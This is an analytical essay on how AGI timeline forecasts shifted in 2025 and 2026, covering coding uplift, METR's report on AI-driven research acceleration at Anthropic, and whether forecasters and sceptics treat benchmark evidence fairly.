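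The AI Futures Project uses a similar marker, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, from August 2026, forecasts when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put uplift at 2 and the level needed at about 20. He expected the amount above 1 to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

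This marker could also push the forecast back. Kokotajlo's uplift estimate of 2 relies partly on staff opinions. METR's trial of programmers suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this range was too low. If a better trial confirmed 1.2, the same calculation would give 33 months, or 44 months at 1.04, which would move the forecast to 2029 or 2030.

Most of the other stated conditions would make forecasts earlier, but the forecasters' arguments also imply that some results should make them later. Scores on secret tests of unusual skills might stay flat for a year while the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising. The number of months by which success on messy tasks lags success on clean ones might grow. Models might still fail to improve on their researchers' good decisions even while writing nearly all the code. Any of these results would count against a shared ability.

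### Why many forecasts lengthened in 2025

Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, had made many people expect AGI soon. They hoped that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would also improve messier work. By late 2025 the models were much better at mathematics and code but still could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this gap had lengthened his own forecast, because it ruled out one route to very rapid gains.

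Cost was another reason. Wiblin attributed more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to letting them think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them. Toby Ord, a researcher who has studied these costs, estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as text prediction. Separately, the AI 2027 team added one to two years to its forecast by better accounting for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the expected date for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year.

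Benchmark progress did not slow in this period. GPT-5 disappointed many users, but its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was in line with the faster trend that had begun in 2024. Extrapolating the scores would have given forecasters no reason to push their dates back. Many did so because a prediction about other kinds of work had failed, which suggests that they don't rely on benchmarks alone.

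### Why forecasts shortened again in 2026

Coding agents changed many people's minds within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to take another decade to work. By December, after trying newer ones, he compared them to a powerful alien tool.

AI agents can suddenly become useful even if their underlying abilities improve gradually. Suppose that a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete the task 13 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, it will complete the task 61 per cent of the time. The improvement in each step is small, but only the better agent is worth using. In a February update to its account of 2025, 80,000 Hours (2026) suggested that agents had perhaps crossed a threshold like this. It did not know whether the underlying technology was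 improving any faster, and thought the new excitement was probably excessive.

If that is right, the popularity of coding agents is better evidence of how capable models are than of how fast they are improving. It can still justify an earlier date, because if a forecaster had underestimated current models, less progress remains than they thought.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relied on both measurements and impressions. It moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because METR's new results pointed to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80 per cent horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every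 four months, that cut alone brings his forecast forward by about six months, a third of his revision. The revised horizon rests on his judgement of one model, and someone less impressed by it could have kept the old figure.

When Wiblin reviewed the evidence in July, task lengths were still doubling about every four months. He had expected this, so it did not change his forecast. He shortened his timeline for other reasons, including useful agents arriving about a year earlier than he had expected, faster revenue growth, and Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research. Models' poor performance at messy work pushed the other way, but overall his forecast moved about a year closer.

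He also withdrew one of his reasons for lengthening it. An analysis by Redwood Research found that the cost of successful AI work on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3 per cent of the human cost, even as the tasks got longer. Models were using more computing power mainly because people were giving them bigger jobs. Ord's estimate about reinforcement learning also looked less certain, since it relied on limited data from early reasoning models.

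### METR's report from inside Anthropic

The largest revision followed METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine this with METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and conclude that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

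All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by a lot. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. Greenblatt's formula equates a 1.7-fold speed-up with staff working about 3.7 times as fast, which is close to the figure he had said would radically shorten his forecast. But the conversion is very uncertain, and the exponents he considers plausible give figures from 2.8 to 11.

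If a model gives a result a 4 per cent chance and it happens, either the model or the measurement is probably wrong. If a rival model gave the same result a 50 per cent chance and the measurement were perfect, the result would favour the rival by 12.5 to 1. If measurement error meant there was a 20 per cent chance of seeing that result even when the original model was right, the ratio would fall to 2.5 to 1.

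METR's measurement is far from perfect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the data, and was only 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison. Staff in informal polls claimed to be up to 12 times as fast, but METR dismissed those polls as very weak evidence.

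Readers cannot judge much of the remaining evidence for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The report did weaken one rival explanation for the acceleration, which is that Anthropic's progress jumped once because Mythos was an unusually large model and then returned to its old rate. Wiblin thought in July that this might have happened, and added that a further speed-up in the next release would be a big deal. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump could still explain the public models, but not METR's data on unreleased ones. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic had originally credited human research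 for the jump. If METR is right, AI's contribution has grown a great deal since then.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, another newsletter post, Zvi complains that many of these revisions only make up for an earlier failure to update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing rapid internal progress. But the companies have products to sell and investors to attract, so they might describe their progress that way whether or not it was exceptional. METR, an outside investigator with access to the data, has less reason to exaggerate, so the same claim is stronger evidence when METR makes it. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50 per cent.

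METR's result is a good reason to expect fast progress on easily checked tasks to continue, but it is little evidence of whether the underlying ability is general. Developers who used AI to train each skill separately would also get faster at training those skills, so the biggest revision of the year does little to resolve the dispute about untested tasks.

### Can the forecasters' view lose?

Critics charge that the forecasters have made their view impossible to refute by counting a test that models pass as evidence of growing general ability, and a test that models fail as one that models will pass later.

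A forecaster who would dismiss a failure as "not yet" can't also count successes as evidence. In the invented example, a rise on the secret test favoured a shared ability because a failure would have counted against it. Dismissing a failure as "not yet" implies that failure was quite likely even with a shared ability. If the forecaster puts that probability at 0.6, the same as under separate skills, then a rise had a probability of 0.4 under both views and is no evidence for either. "Not yet" is a fair reply to a failure only if the forecaster also says when the model should pass.

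The AI 2027 forecasters have done better than the charge suggests. They wrote a detailed scenario with dates and regularly publish comparisons of it with events. In their August update, they admit that China had not consolidated its AI projects, which the scenario predicted for mid-2026. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. They wondered whether a different survey would have been a better measure, which is the kind of excuse critics complain about, but they still counted the prediction as a miss.

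The forecasters' choice of evidence leaves more room for bias. Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on coding uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the main assumptions for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people working separately. The update acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

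Forecasters can also change their dates more easily than their reading of benchmark gains. A forecaster can move from 2027 to 2030 and back while still believing that every gain reflects general ability. The employee who told Wiblin that he no longer expected large spillovers from reinforcement learning had changed both his date and his reading.

Some of the forecast dates are now close enough to test. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this as a more precise, falsifiable claim and gives it a probability of about 6 per cent. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is also testable, but only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition is reasonable because the forecast is about what is technically feasible. However, Anthropic's chief executive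 has called for a slower pace and other companies have supported him, so the forecasters could blame a miss on a slowdown. They could prevent this by saying now how many months they would add for a pause of a given length.

### Do sceptics abandon tests once models pass them?

Forecasters complain in turn that sceptics propose a test as a sign of real intelligence, then lose interest in it once a model passes. They can point to late 2025, when several prominent critics said that AI could not do significant jobs until it became far more reliable, learned continually or had a very different design. Useful coding agents arrived within months, without any visible breakthrough in continual learning. These agents still can't do whole jobs, so the critics' strongest claims haven't been disproved, but anyone who predicted that agents would be useless without such a breakthrough was wrong.

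Sceptics sometimes have a good reason to stop counting a test as evidence. If developers train each skill separately, models should pass a benchmark soon after it becomes famous, and passing it is then weak evidence of ability on other tasks. But a sceptic who explains a pass this way should have expected it. Someone who cited the near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as evidence against general ability can't treat Astra's much higher score in September as irrelevant, because a low score is evidence against general ability only if a high score would have been evidence for it.

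Some critics have described harder tests that models have yet to pass, such as completing freelance jobs without help or earning a university degree remotely. The Remote Labor Index already tests freelance work, and scores on it are rising. Critics who consider it a fair test should say in advance what score would change their minds.

So far, forecasters who expected fast progress have been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public both expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took 6 to 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that there was a significant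 chance of AGI by 2030, so he has a stake in the outcome, though he also judges his own forecasts to have been too slow.

A separate study described by 80,000 Hours found that relatively bullish forecasters' predictions of AI's benchmark scores in 2025 were about right on average. They expected the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30 billion. Predicting both scores and revenue correctly would be good evidence that a forecaster understands the trend, but weaker evidence that they are right about tasks nobody has trained models to do.

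Naam and the AI Futures Project now disagree about the length of real research tasks that models complete for AI companies' staff, which the companies can measure. For a superhuman AI researcher to exist in 2027, the gap that Naam sees between these tasks and the forecasts would have to close within about a year. If the companies keep publishing the data, at least one side should have to revise its view by the end of 2027.
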